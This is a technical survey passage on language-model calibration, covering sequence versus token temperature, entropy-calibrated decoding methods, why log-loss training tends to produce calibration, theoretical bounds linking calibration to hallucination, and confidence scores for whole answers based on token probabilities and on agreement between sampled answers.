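| Squared by sequence | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.058 |

With token temperature, A and B have weights of 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, so A gets 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. With sequence temperature, A's two outputs have weights of 0.09 each and B's has 0.16, so A gets 0.18/0.34 = 0.53. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains that token temperature adds up the probabilities of all the continuations and then raises the total to a power, while sequence temperature raises each probability to the power before adding.

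Squaring by token made the most likely output, B, less likely than before. It also raised the entropy slightly, although lowering the temperature is meant to make a model more predictable. Mattei and Loureiro prove that lowering the temperature never raises the entropy of a single choice, or of whole outputs under sequence temperature. With a similar two-token example, they show that lowering token temperature can raise the entropy of whole outputs. This can happen because a lower temperature favors the more likely first token, whose continuation may be less predictable. Whether this matters much in real language models is an open question. In tests by Cao and colleagues, lower token temperatures did reduce entropy.

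Braverman and colleagues proved that sequence temperature can calibrate entropy without increasing log loss. The developer chooses the temperature parameter α that gives the lowest log loss on human text. By the same reasoning as for tokens, log loss then equals entropy, with entropy averaged over texts that the model generates from start to finish. Log loss can't get worse, because the options include α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

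The obstacle is the sum in the denominator, which covers every possible output. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls token temperature a "myopic" approximation that avoids this sum by adjusting one token at a time. As the temperature approaches zero, the approximation becomes greedy decoding, which can miss the most likely output, as it did in the toy model with "yes" and "ok".

Karan and Du avoid computing the sum by trial and error. Their method drafts a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there, and decides at random whether to keep the new version, with odds that depend on the sharpened probabilities of both versions. The sum is the denominator of both probabilities, so it cancels out of the odds. The method makes ten such attempts before moving on to the next block. For answers of typical length in their tests,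 it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math 7B got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a low token temperature and 74.8% with this method. Karan and Du tested reasoning but not calibration. They raised probabilities to the fourth power because that gave the best accuracy. This amounts to a temperature of 0.25, far below anything Cao and colleagues tried, so the entropy may well have been too low.

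### Looking ahead

Other researchers try to find the right probability for each token directly. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that sequence temperature is the same as token temperature with a correction that shrinks a token's weight if what follows it is uncertain. In the example, the corrected weight of A is 0.6² × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.18, and the weight of B is 0.4² × 1² = 0.16. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same effect using Rényi entropy, a measure related to ordinary entropy. Sequence temperature favors tokens whose continuations have lower Rényi entropy. *Power-SMC* (2026) draws tokens from a simpler distribution and corrects for the difference with importance weights.

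Braverman and colleagues had already tried a rough version of this in 2019. Their correction looks only one step ahead and multiplies the probability of each candidate token v by

$$e^{-\alpha H(v)}$$

where H(v) is the entropy of the next prediction if the model chooses v. They again choose α to minimize log loss on human text. On the Penn Treebank LSTM, this lowered the perplexity of long generations by almost 20 points. The original gap was 35 points, so more than half of it disappeared. The proof for this method is weaker than for sequence temperature, since it covers only prefixes that people wrote.

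They also print samples from a Transformer before and after the correction, and describe the corrected ones as shorter and more concise. But for the longer set of samples, they picked prompts on which the original model had produced unusually long texts, so a second sample from the original model would probably have been shorter too.

Cao and colleagues extend the idea from one step to the whole remaining text. Their method, future-entropy scaling, gives each candidate token v at step t a weight of

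$$P(v\mid\text{prefix})^{1+\alpha_t}\;e^{-\alpha_t F(v)}$$

where F(v) is the total entropy of everything the model would write after v. In the example, F is log 2 for A and 0 for B. With α = 1, the weights are 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 and 0.16, exactly as with sequence temperature. In general the two only approximately agree.

Nobody can calculate F exactly for a long text, so the method learns to predict it, working backwards from the last token. At the last step there is no future, so the method only fits α. At the step before, it samples continuations to estimate how much entropy follows each candidate, trains predictors on the results, and fits that step's α. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the first token.

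The proof assumes that a developer can train these predictors to have a small average error, δ, on new text. The calibration error per token is then at most 2δ plus a small term for imperfect fitting of the α values, and log loss is no higher than before. Cao and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because neural networks learn most things well enough on data like their training data, but haven't tested it for this task.

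They also say that the method is impractical. It needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token. For 1,024 steps and a vocabulary of 50,000, that makes about 51 million predictors, each with its own set of sampled continuations. The theorem shows that calibrating entropy doesn't have to reduce diversity, but developers can't yet use the method.

In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) present EPIC, a version that runs on real models. It uses the same factor as the one-step correction, but H(v) covers the next four steps. To save time, EPIC first adds the random noise that decides which token to sample, then estimates future entropy only for tokens that could still be sampled. Ahmed and Singh calculate that this leaves about four candidates per step.

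Ahmed and Singh plot entropy against log loss and report that EPIC follows the target much more closely than the usual cutoff rules, which drop unlikely tokens before sampling. As with the one-step method, their proof covers only human-written prefixes, so the plot is the main evidence that EPIC calibrates generated text. They also say EPIC steers away from both repetition and gibberish, but the formula can't do both at once, because a positive α penalizes high future entropy and a negative α penalizes low future entropy.

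They also tested the quality of the output. ChatGPT-5 judged each method's stories and news summaries against those from a cutoff rule called min-p:

| Method | Stories: wins against min-p | Summaries: wins against min-p |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58% | 56% |
| Top 50 tokens only | 54% | 49% |
| Most likely tokens, up to a total of 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0% | 2% |

EPIC's stories also shared less wording with one another than those of any other method except temperature 1.5, which produced mostly gibberish. The comparison doesn't include a temperature slightly below 1, which is the simplest way to reduce entropy.

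On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, EPIC scored 85.37% and greedy decoding, the next-best method, scored 79.27%. Ahmed and Singh used a random subset of the problems and did not give its size, but every score in their table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 82. If they used 82 problems, EPIC solved 70 and greedy decoding solved 65, a difference that could well be due to chance.

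## Why training on log loss tends to produce calibration

Developers train base models to predict text, not to be calibrated, yet the models' next-token probabilities come close to matching observed frequencies. This is probably because a simple change to a miscalibrated model's probabilities can lower its log loss, and training to reduce that loss should find many such changes.

### The slope of the loss

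Take any set A of outputs, and let p(A|x) be the total probability the model gives to A after prompt x. Multiply the probability of every output in A by e^t, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1 again. A negative t makes A less likely, and t = 0 changes nothing. The loss on a real output y becomes

$$-\log p_t(y\mid x)=-\log p(y\mid x)-t\,\mathbf 1[y\in A]+\log\bigl(1-p(A\mid x)+e^{t}p(A\mid x)\bigr)$$

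Average this over prompts and real outputs, and take the slope at t = 0:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p_t(y\mid x)\bigr]\Big|_{t=0}=\mathbb E\bigl[p(A\mid x)\bigr]-P(y\in A)$$

The slope is the model's average probability for A minus the rate at which real outputs fall in A. If the model gives A too much probability, the slope is positive and a small negative t lowers the loss. The loss is convex in t, so if the slope is zero, no value of t lowers it.

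Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 on certain questions, but the real answer falls in A only 60% of the time. The slope is 0.1, and the best adjustment moves 0.7 to 0.6. In log-odds, that is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.7/0.3) = 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44. The saving per question is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3}=-0.092+0.115=0.023\text{ nats}$$

A single t for all prompts tests only whether the average probability is correct, and the rain forecaster with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 also got that right. We get the usual definition of calibration by letting t depend on the probability the model assigns to A, so that it can lower A's probability only where the model assigns 0.7. If no such adjustment lowers the loss, A happens 70% of the time when the model assigns it 0.7, and likewise for every other value.

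Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its most likely class of outputs is calibrated if and only if the model is locally loss-optimal, meaning that no adjustment from a particular family lowers its expected loss. A locally loss-optimal model's loss can still be far from the minimum. The frequency-only model is locally loss-optimal for adjustments that use only its stated probabilities.

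The same calculation gives the earlier result on temperature. Replacing 1[y ∈ A] with log p(y|x) changes the temperature of whole outputs, and the slope becomes log loss minus entropy.

### Which errors training is likely to remove

Training may leave rare errors uncorrected because fixing them barely lowers the average loss. If questions where the model gives 0.7 instead of the correct 0.6 make up one in a million training examples, fixing the error lowers the average loss by only 0.00000002 nats. The reduction also shrinks with the square of the gap, so correcting 0.70 to 0.69 lowers the loss by about 0.0002 nats per question, compared with 0.023 for correcting 0.7 to 0.6.

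The network must also be able to make the adjustment. It writes one token at a time, so making A less likely means changing probabilities from the first token on. The exact change is to multiply the probability of each candidate token v by

$$1+(e^t-1)\,P(A\mid \text{prefix},v)$$

and rescale. Take the toy model that writes only "yes" and "ok", and suppose we want to halve the weight of outputs that repeat a word. A repeat follows "yes" with probability 0.4 and "ok" with probability 0.7. The first-token probability of "yes" therefore has to be multiplied by 0.8 and that of "ok" by 0.65. To do this, the network has to estimate the chance of a repeat before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues show that, given such estimates, a small addition to the network is enough to make the change. Training is therefore more likely to calibrate a model on features of the output that it can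 predict in advance.

Finally, the identity holds only for the distribution over which we average the loss. A model could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, and the errors could cancel out over the whole training mix. This is why Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that the model is locally loss-optimal on each test set separately. Teacher forcing also uses only prefixes from the training data, so the loss doesn't directly constrain probabilities after prefixes the model wrote itself. This is consistent with the drift in long generations.

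### How small gains limit the error

Real training always leaves some possible reduction in loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, worked out how large the calibration error can be when that remaining reduction is small. They consider yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the top token was right. They measure the remaining reduction by the post-processing gap, which is the most that adjusting each forecast, based only on its value, could lower the expected loss. For log loss, the adjustment may shift the log-odds by at most 4, and forecasts with similar log-odds must get similar shifts.

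They measure calibration by averaging outcome minus forecast, multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies gradually with the forecast. The error is the largest average that any such weighting can produce. With the weights defined on log-odds, they prove that

$$2\times\text{error}^2\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;4\times\text{error}$$

In the 0.7-for-0.6 example, the error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.023, which lies between 0.02 and 0.4. The first inequality implies that if the gap is G, the error is at most √(G/2). For the largest Pythia model, the two-parameter correction reduced the loss by about 0.001 nats per token. If no permitted adjustment could reduce it by more than that, the model's error would be at most 0.022.

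The theorem concerns expected loss on the whole distribution, and it doesn't show that neural networks reach a small gap. Błasiok and colleagues argue that they should, because a network could make such adjustments with a few extra layers. They prove a version of this for training that minimizes squared loss plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity. Suppose adjusting a network's forecasts adds at most one unit of complexity, and the adjusted network is among those training can choose. If an adjustment reduced the squared loss by more than λ, training would have chosen the adjusted network instead. The gap is therefore at most λ, and the calibration error is at most √λ. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the same gap to derive a guarantee for training with the common penalty on squared weights. For the usual training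 of deep networks, Błasiok and colleagues offer only a conjecture, which they call informal and speculative.

### Low loss without calibration

A model can reach the lowest loss available to it and still be badly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input x and two equally common outcomes. For "no" cases, x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and for "yes" cases from −1 to 3. The outcome is therefore equally likely to be "yes" or "no" when x is between −1 and 1, and certain otherwise. Logistic regression can fit only an S-shaped curve, and the best one is roughly σ(1.45x). When it predicts a probability of 0.80 for "yes", the outcome is "yes" half the time, and when it predicts 0.85, the outcome is always "yes". Adjusting the forecasts would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent the adjustment.

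Large networks can represent such adjustments, but they can also overfit. Older image classifiers were trained on the same small datasets many times, so a low training loss didn't mean a low loss on new images. Many large language models see most of their training text only once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why the older classifiers were overconfident and newer models are not.

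Reward-based training creates no such pressure towards calibration. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of similar questions and B on 40%, and the model can't tell the questions apart. If it answers A with probability q and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer, its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and a model gives it with probability q. The average reward for correct answers is highest at q = 1, whereas average log loss is lowest at q = 0.6. A model that maximizes the reward will therefore always answer A and be right 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss were better calibrated than a version that had also been trained on preferences between answers. This result agrees with the argument but covers only one family of models.

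Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading also penalizes a model for admitting uncertainty, because "I don't know" scores nothing while a guess might score a point. They found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks. They propose stating a confidence threshold c in the instructions and deducting c/(1 − c) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above c. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2). This scoring rewards a model for correctly deciding when to answer, but not for stating accurate probabilities.

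### Calibration and false statements

A good predictor of text has to assign some probability to statements it has never seen, and many of those are false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this to derive a lower bound on how often a calibrated model makes false statements.

They consider arbitrary statements, whose truth no rule reveals, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Let g(y) be the probability that the model makes statement y, in any wording, and p(y) its rate in real text. The model is calibrated if, for every value z,

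$$\mathbb E_{y\sim g}\bigl[p(y)\mid g(y)=z\bigr]=z$$

Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.0001, or 0.1 in total. It is calibrated on this group if 10% of real statements come from the group. If only ten of the 1,000 are true and those ten make up the whole 10%, the model is still calibrated, although 99% of the statements it generates from this group are false.

To estimate how much probability belongs to unseen statements, Kalai and Vempala use a method known as Good–Turing. The share of training examples that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of the training statements appear once, about 20% of future statements will be new. A calibrated model can't simply give this 20% to statements it has already seen, and it can't tell which unseen statements are true. With at least 99% probability,

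$$\text{false rate}\ge\text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of training examples. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between g and a version of p averaged within each group of statements that get similar probabilities from the model. With a million examples, 20% of them seen once and 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms come to 0.003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then make false statements at least 19% of the time.

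The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The first two assumptions make the task easier than it is in real use, but the third is a strong restriction. It excludes arithmetic, for example, because a model can learn the rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arithmetic facts with the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model can learn only from text that mentions it. The bound also doesn't explain errors on facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala expect most paper titles to appear many times, so invented references need some other explanation.

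### A bound that needs only one set

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to include prompts, "I don't know" answers and other kinds of error. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now use the model as a classifier that accepts a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test this classifier on an equal mix of real texts, which are all valid, and randomly chosen errors. Then

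$$\text{error rate of the model}\ge 2\times\text{error rate of the classifier}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the accepted texts and the share of real texts that are accepted.

The proof splits twice the classifier's error rate into the share of real texts it rejects and the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the model's total probability for them. The share of real texts rejected is at most δ more than the model's probability for all rejected texts. That probability is divided between rejected errors and rejected valid texts, and the valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E|.

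The calibration term δ is the size of the slope in the identity above when A is the set of accepted texts. Kalai and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these texts by s instead of e^t, which gives the same slope at s = 1. The argument therefore works if, after training, rescaling the probabilities of this one set would not lower the loss. It doesn't require the model to be calibrated at every probability.

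A model can avoid errors if it is not calibrated in this sense. A model that always outputs "I don't know" produces no false statements, but if only 2% of responses in real text are "I don't know", δ is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

Kalai and colleagues summarize their result for arbitrary facts by saying that if 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem guarantees less than this, especially for small datasets, because it also subtracts (35 + 6 log N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. In this example, with 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

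### Tests and objections

The evidence that δ is small in real models is indirect. Both papers cite the GPT-4 report's multiple-choice results, although Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that these results concern a different kind of calibration from theirs. Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing how many training texts and how many generated texts exceed the threshold. It is uncertain whether training can easily rescale the set of texts above the threshold, since the threshold applies to the probability of the complete text. A network could probably predict that probability for a birthday in a fixed format, but less easily for a long document.

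Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training small bigram models, which predict each token from the one before, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is how the rate of false statements could stay so far below the share of facts that appeared once.

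Miao and Kearns also made models less calibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training reduced the rate of false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, the same kind of repetition at the end increased the rate, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. So although miscalibration lowers the minimum possible rate of false statements, it doesn't ensure that a model makes fewer of them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

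Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that under the same assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any model that generates new statements will probably generate false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, then with 95% probability at least 98% of a model's new statements are false. They conclude that calibration isn't the essential cause. It matters because it forces the model to generate new statements, so giving it up helps only if the model then generates fewer of them.

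This makes the third assumption even more important, because that assumption presupposes the conclusion that a model can't generalize to new truths. Das and Srivastava also point out that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the training data could produce, whether or not it is true. Their own experiment with models trained on customer reviews doesn't test truth either, because they counted an output as a hallucination if it didn't read like a review.

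The 2023 paper does not conclude that false statements are unavoidable, although its title suggests this. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids them by answering from a database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, likewise says that models can abstain. But a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold right answers too. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it would have to refuse every question to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this problem with a simulated model that is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time.

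## Confidence that a complete answer is right

A model can write a fluent answer that is wrong, so users want to know how likely an answer is to be right. They can estimate this by combining the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. The first method is easiest to test on tasks with one correct output, such as turning a question into a database query.

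### Combining token probabilities

Suppose an output has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T. Three common scores are:

$$\text{product}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr)^{1/T},\qquad \text{minimum}=\min_t p_t$$

The product of the token probabilities is the model's probability for that exact output, and it falls quickly with length. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each give 0.99^100 = 0.37. This low value can be correct, because an output with a 1% chance of error at every token is free of errors only 37% of the time. The geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it gives the probability of a typical token, not of the whole output. The minimum uses only the probability of the least certain token.

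| Score | 100 tokens at 0.99 | 19 tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The minimum always lies between the other two. It is close to the product when nearly all the uncertainty is about one token, such as a database column name.

The product of the token probabilities is the right forecast only if exactly one output counts as correct. If a query has two equally good forms and the model gives each a probability of 0.45, the model has a 90% chance of being right, but the product for either form is 0.45.

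### Programs and database queries

*Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) tested models that translate requests into programs, a task known as semantic parsing. Two of its datasets, SMCalFlow and TreeDST, contain requests to a digital assistant, such as "Do I have anything going on tonight?" The other two, Spider and CoSQL, contain questions to answer with SQL database queries.

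They first tested single tokens with teacher forcing. The models were fairly well calibrated on the assistant requests and clearly overconfident on the database questions. T5-small, with 60 million parameters, had an ECE of 1.3% on SMCalFlow and 7.6% on Spider. SMCalFlow has about 14 times as much training data, so they retrained the model on as many SMCalFlow examples as Spider has. ECE rose only to 2.4%, so the amount of data explains little of the difference.

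They then tested whole programs that the models generated themselves. A program counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. On SMCalFlow, sequence-level ECE depended heavily on how they combined the token probabilities:

| Model | ECE with the minimum | ECE with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| MISO | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| BART-large | 6.2% | 16.9% |
| T5-large | 8.3% | 18.0% |

BART and T5 write programs as text, including many brackets and keywords that the grammar makes nearly certain. These tokens raise the mean, which makes doubtful tokens harder to detect. The choice of score made no difference for MISO, which builds a program as a graph. The comparison leaves out the product of the token probabilities, the only one of these scores that is a probability of the whole program.

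Spider's test questions concern databases that don't appear in its training data, which probably explains much of the overconfidence. As inputs became less like the training data, confidence fell along with accuracy on SMCalFlow but rose on Spider. The strict grading also contributed, since it counted a query as wrong if it had single quotes in place of double quotes. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran the queries and compared the results instead, one of the T5 models was less overconfident, though still not calibrated.

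In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the product of token probabilities. Their simpler method, Platt scaling, applies to the product the same two-number correction that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied to top-token probabilities. They fitted it on about 1,000 queries already marked right or wrong. Their other method also uses 20 alternative queries, ten from random sampling and ten from beam search. It splits the chosen query into clauses and calculates the share of alternatives that contain each clause. In one example, the model selected a shipment number instead of an invoice number, and only 15% of the alternatives contained that clause. The method adds these shares to the correction, each with its own weight.

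| Dataset and model | ECE: product | ECE: Platt scaling | ECE: with clauses | AUC: Platt scaling | AUC: with clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5 3B | 16.3% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.4% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.72 |

AUC is the chance that a correct query gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Platt scaling can't change AUC because it rescales the scores without reordering them. The clause counts improve both the scale and the order of the scores.

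The 41.6% ECE is probably mostly underconfidence. The two models were about equally accurate on Spider, and Platt scaling gave most of T5's queries a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, so Llama was probably wrong on no more than a quarter of its queries. Overconfidence can't add more than the error rate to ECE. A product that covers only one of several correct ways to write a query would produce this kind of underconfidence.

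### Counting answers by meaning

Open questions allow far more wordings than database queries do, and the probability of an answer such as "Paris" is the sum over all the texts that express it. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate this sum by sampling:

1. Show the model five worked examples followed by a question. The examples set the style of the response, which can be a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.
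2. Sample 50 responses at temperature 1.
3. Reduce each response to a short answer. A simple program does this for most of the math responses, and the language model Qwen3-14B does it for full sentences.
4. For trivia and other factual questions, ask Qwen3-14B which answers mean the same thing, and group them.
5. Take the largest group's share of the 50 responses as the confidence.
6. Check whether that group's answer matches the reference, and compare confidence with accuracy over up to 10,000 questions.

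If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70. The model is semantically calibrated if the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 0.70. Step 6 uses smooth ECE with a fixed width of 0.05.

Fifty samples give only a rough estimate, and taking the largest group biases it upwards. Suppose a model is split evenly between two answers, and each turns out right half the time. The larger group will contain about 28 of the 50 responses on average, so the measured confidence will average about 0.56. The model looks overconfident by six percentage points although its probabilities are correct. The bias is small when one answer clearly dominates.

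### Why wordings can be calibrated together

The previous section showed that a model's log loss can fall if it gives some set of outputs the wrong total probability. Nakkiran and colleagues apply this to the set of all wordings of the most common answer. Let c be the confidence in that answer. Their adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of it by

$$e^{\tau(c)}$$

and rescales the rest, where τ is any function of c with values between −1 and 1.

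The theorem is that confidence matches accuracy at every level if and only if no choice of τ lowers the model's expected log loss. The proof works for any way of grouping outputs, including by meaning.

The theorem doesn't show that training removes every useful adjustment. That claim relies on the conjecture that a base model has already learned any improvement that is easy to learn. As the previous section explained, learning to adjust the probability of all "Paris" answers is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers will be distributed. The model doesn't have to know the right answer, so researchers can check this condition without an answer key.

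A base model can plausibly meet the condition when asked for the capital of France. It is less likely to meet it on a long math problem, where it can't tell which answer it will reach until it has worked through the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, and that step-by-step reasoning could break that calibration. They also saw no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, because such training doesn't minimize log loss.

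The argument covers only the most common answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over answers would require a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn. A model could therefore estimate accurately how often its most common answer is correct but divide the remaining probability badly among the alternatives.

### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used grade-school math word problems from GSM8K, mostly competition-level math problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, trivia questions from TriviaQA, and factual questions from SimpleQA that OpenAI's researchers selected to be difficult. Combining the models, datasets and response styles gave more than 650 evaluations.

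| Model and style | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 | TriviaQA and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Well calibrated |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident | Underconfident | Not tested |
| Post-trained, direct answer | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident | Overconfident | Not tested |

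Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference. Calibration error showed no relationship with accuracy. A small model that gets most math problems wrong can still be calibrated if its answers are scattered enough to keep its confidence low.

Among the overconfident models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower calibration error, mostly because higher accuracy by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, a model that gives the same answer all 50 times on every question has a confidence of 1, so its calibration error is its share of wrong answers. The results showed little improvement in calibration beyond this effect.

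As the previous section mentioned, Mistral 7B was less well calibrated after training on preferences. Both post-trained versions in that comparison were built from the base version, so differences in size or original training data can't explain the result.

### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

The underconfidence comes from treating the most common answer's share of the attempts as the probability that this answer is right. Suppose a model reasons through each of 100 problems many times and, on each one, reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts and various wrong answers in the rest. The most common answer is then right on almost all 100 problems, but its share is only 0.6, so confidence is about 40 points too low.

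Voting removes the reasoning model's scattered errors, but it can't help a direct-answer model with the same confidence when that model's favored answer is wrong. The direct-answer model might give the same answer 60% of the time on each of 100 questions, and that answer might be right on 60 of them. Voting would still choose the wrong answer on the other 40.

If a tester scored one randomly drawn answer instead of the majority answer, the reasoning model would be right 60% of the time, which matches its confidence of 0.6. "Underconfident" here applies only to the majority answer, so it isn't a reason to think a single sampled response is more reliable than its share of the vote suggests.

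### Can a model predict its own answers?

To test their condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues added small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K training question and trained the adapter to produce that mix of short answers immediately. For a reasoning model, this meant skipping all the steps. They then measured, on 2,000 held-out questions, how far the adapter was from the best possible prediction:

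$$\text{gap}=\text{adapter's log loss on the model's answers}-\text{entropy of the model's answers}$$

A gap of zero means that the adapter predicts the distribution perfectly. It doesn't mean that the answers are right.

Testing five models with three response styles gave 15 results. The original model was well calibrated where the gap was small and poorly calibrated where it was large. Most of the large gaps came from step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation could reflect some other effect of reasoning. However, the smallest model had both a large gap and a high calibration error when it answered in full sentences without reasoning step by step. This supports the proposed explanation, though a single case can't establish it.

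### What counts as the same answer

The grouping step also affects the confidence. Suppose that, of 50 responses, 20 are "Seattle", 15 are "Seattle, WA" and 15 are "Tacoma". The confidence is 0.70 if the grouping model merges the first two and 0.40 if it keeps them separate.

Merging too many answers causes the opposite problem. If the question asks for a year and the grouping model treats 1912 and 1913 as equivalent, both confidence and measured accuracy may rise. The tested model might remain calibrated, but only for whether the answer is about right. The theorem allows any grouping, so testers can't use it to choose the one that matches the meaning users care about. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid much of this problem in math by comparing final answers as text. For the factual questions, they depend on Qwen3-14B's judgements.

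The choice of questions also matters. The researchers expect different results on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. If most writers repeat a false belief, a model trained on their text may give the same wrong answer 50 times.

### Agreement in newer and post-trained models

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended the test to long scientific answers. They collected 685,000 responses across up to 20 models and seven datasets, and tested whole answers using post-trained and reasoning models. They sampled each prompt ten times and found that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated.

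Scores that multiply token confidences failed to show whether a complete answer was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average response had 2,403 tokens. Even with a confidence of 0.99 for every token, the product for a response of that length is about 3 × 10^−11, whether the answer is right or wrong. Most of those tokens are explanation, and a vast number of explanations could lead to the same conclusion.

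The good results for agreement seem to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' results for post-trained models. Part of the difference may arise because Müller and colleagues asked about each multiple-choice option separately. Most options are wrong, so a model that rejected all four would be right 75% of the time. Their main summary is also the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when calibration is poor, for example if accuracy rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.60 while confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The disagreement on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, is harder to explain because both teams let post-trained models reason step by step, though they used different models, prompts and numbers of samples.

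Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. In this study, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question they tested. Some of the results on GPQA were:

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Majority answer right | ECE | Wrong when agreement is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 36% | 50% |
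| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 80% | 52% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | 79% | 58% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 41% | 48% |

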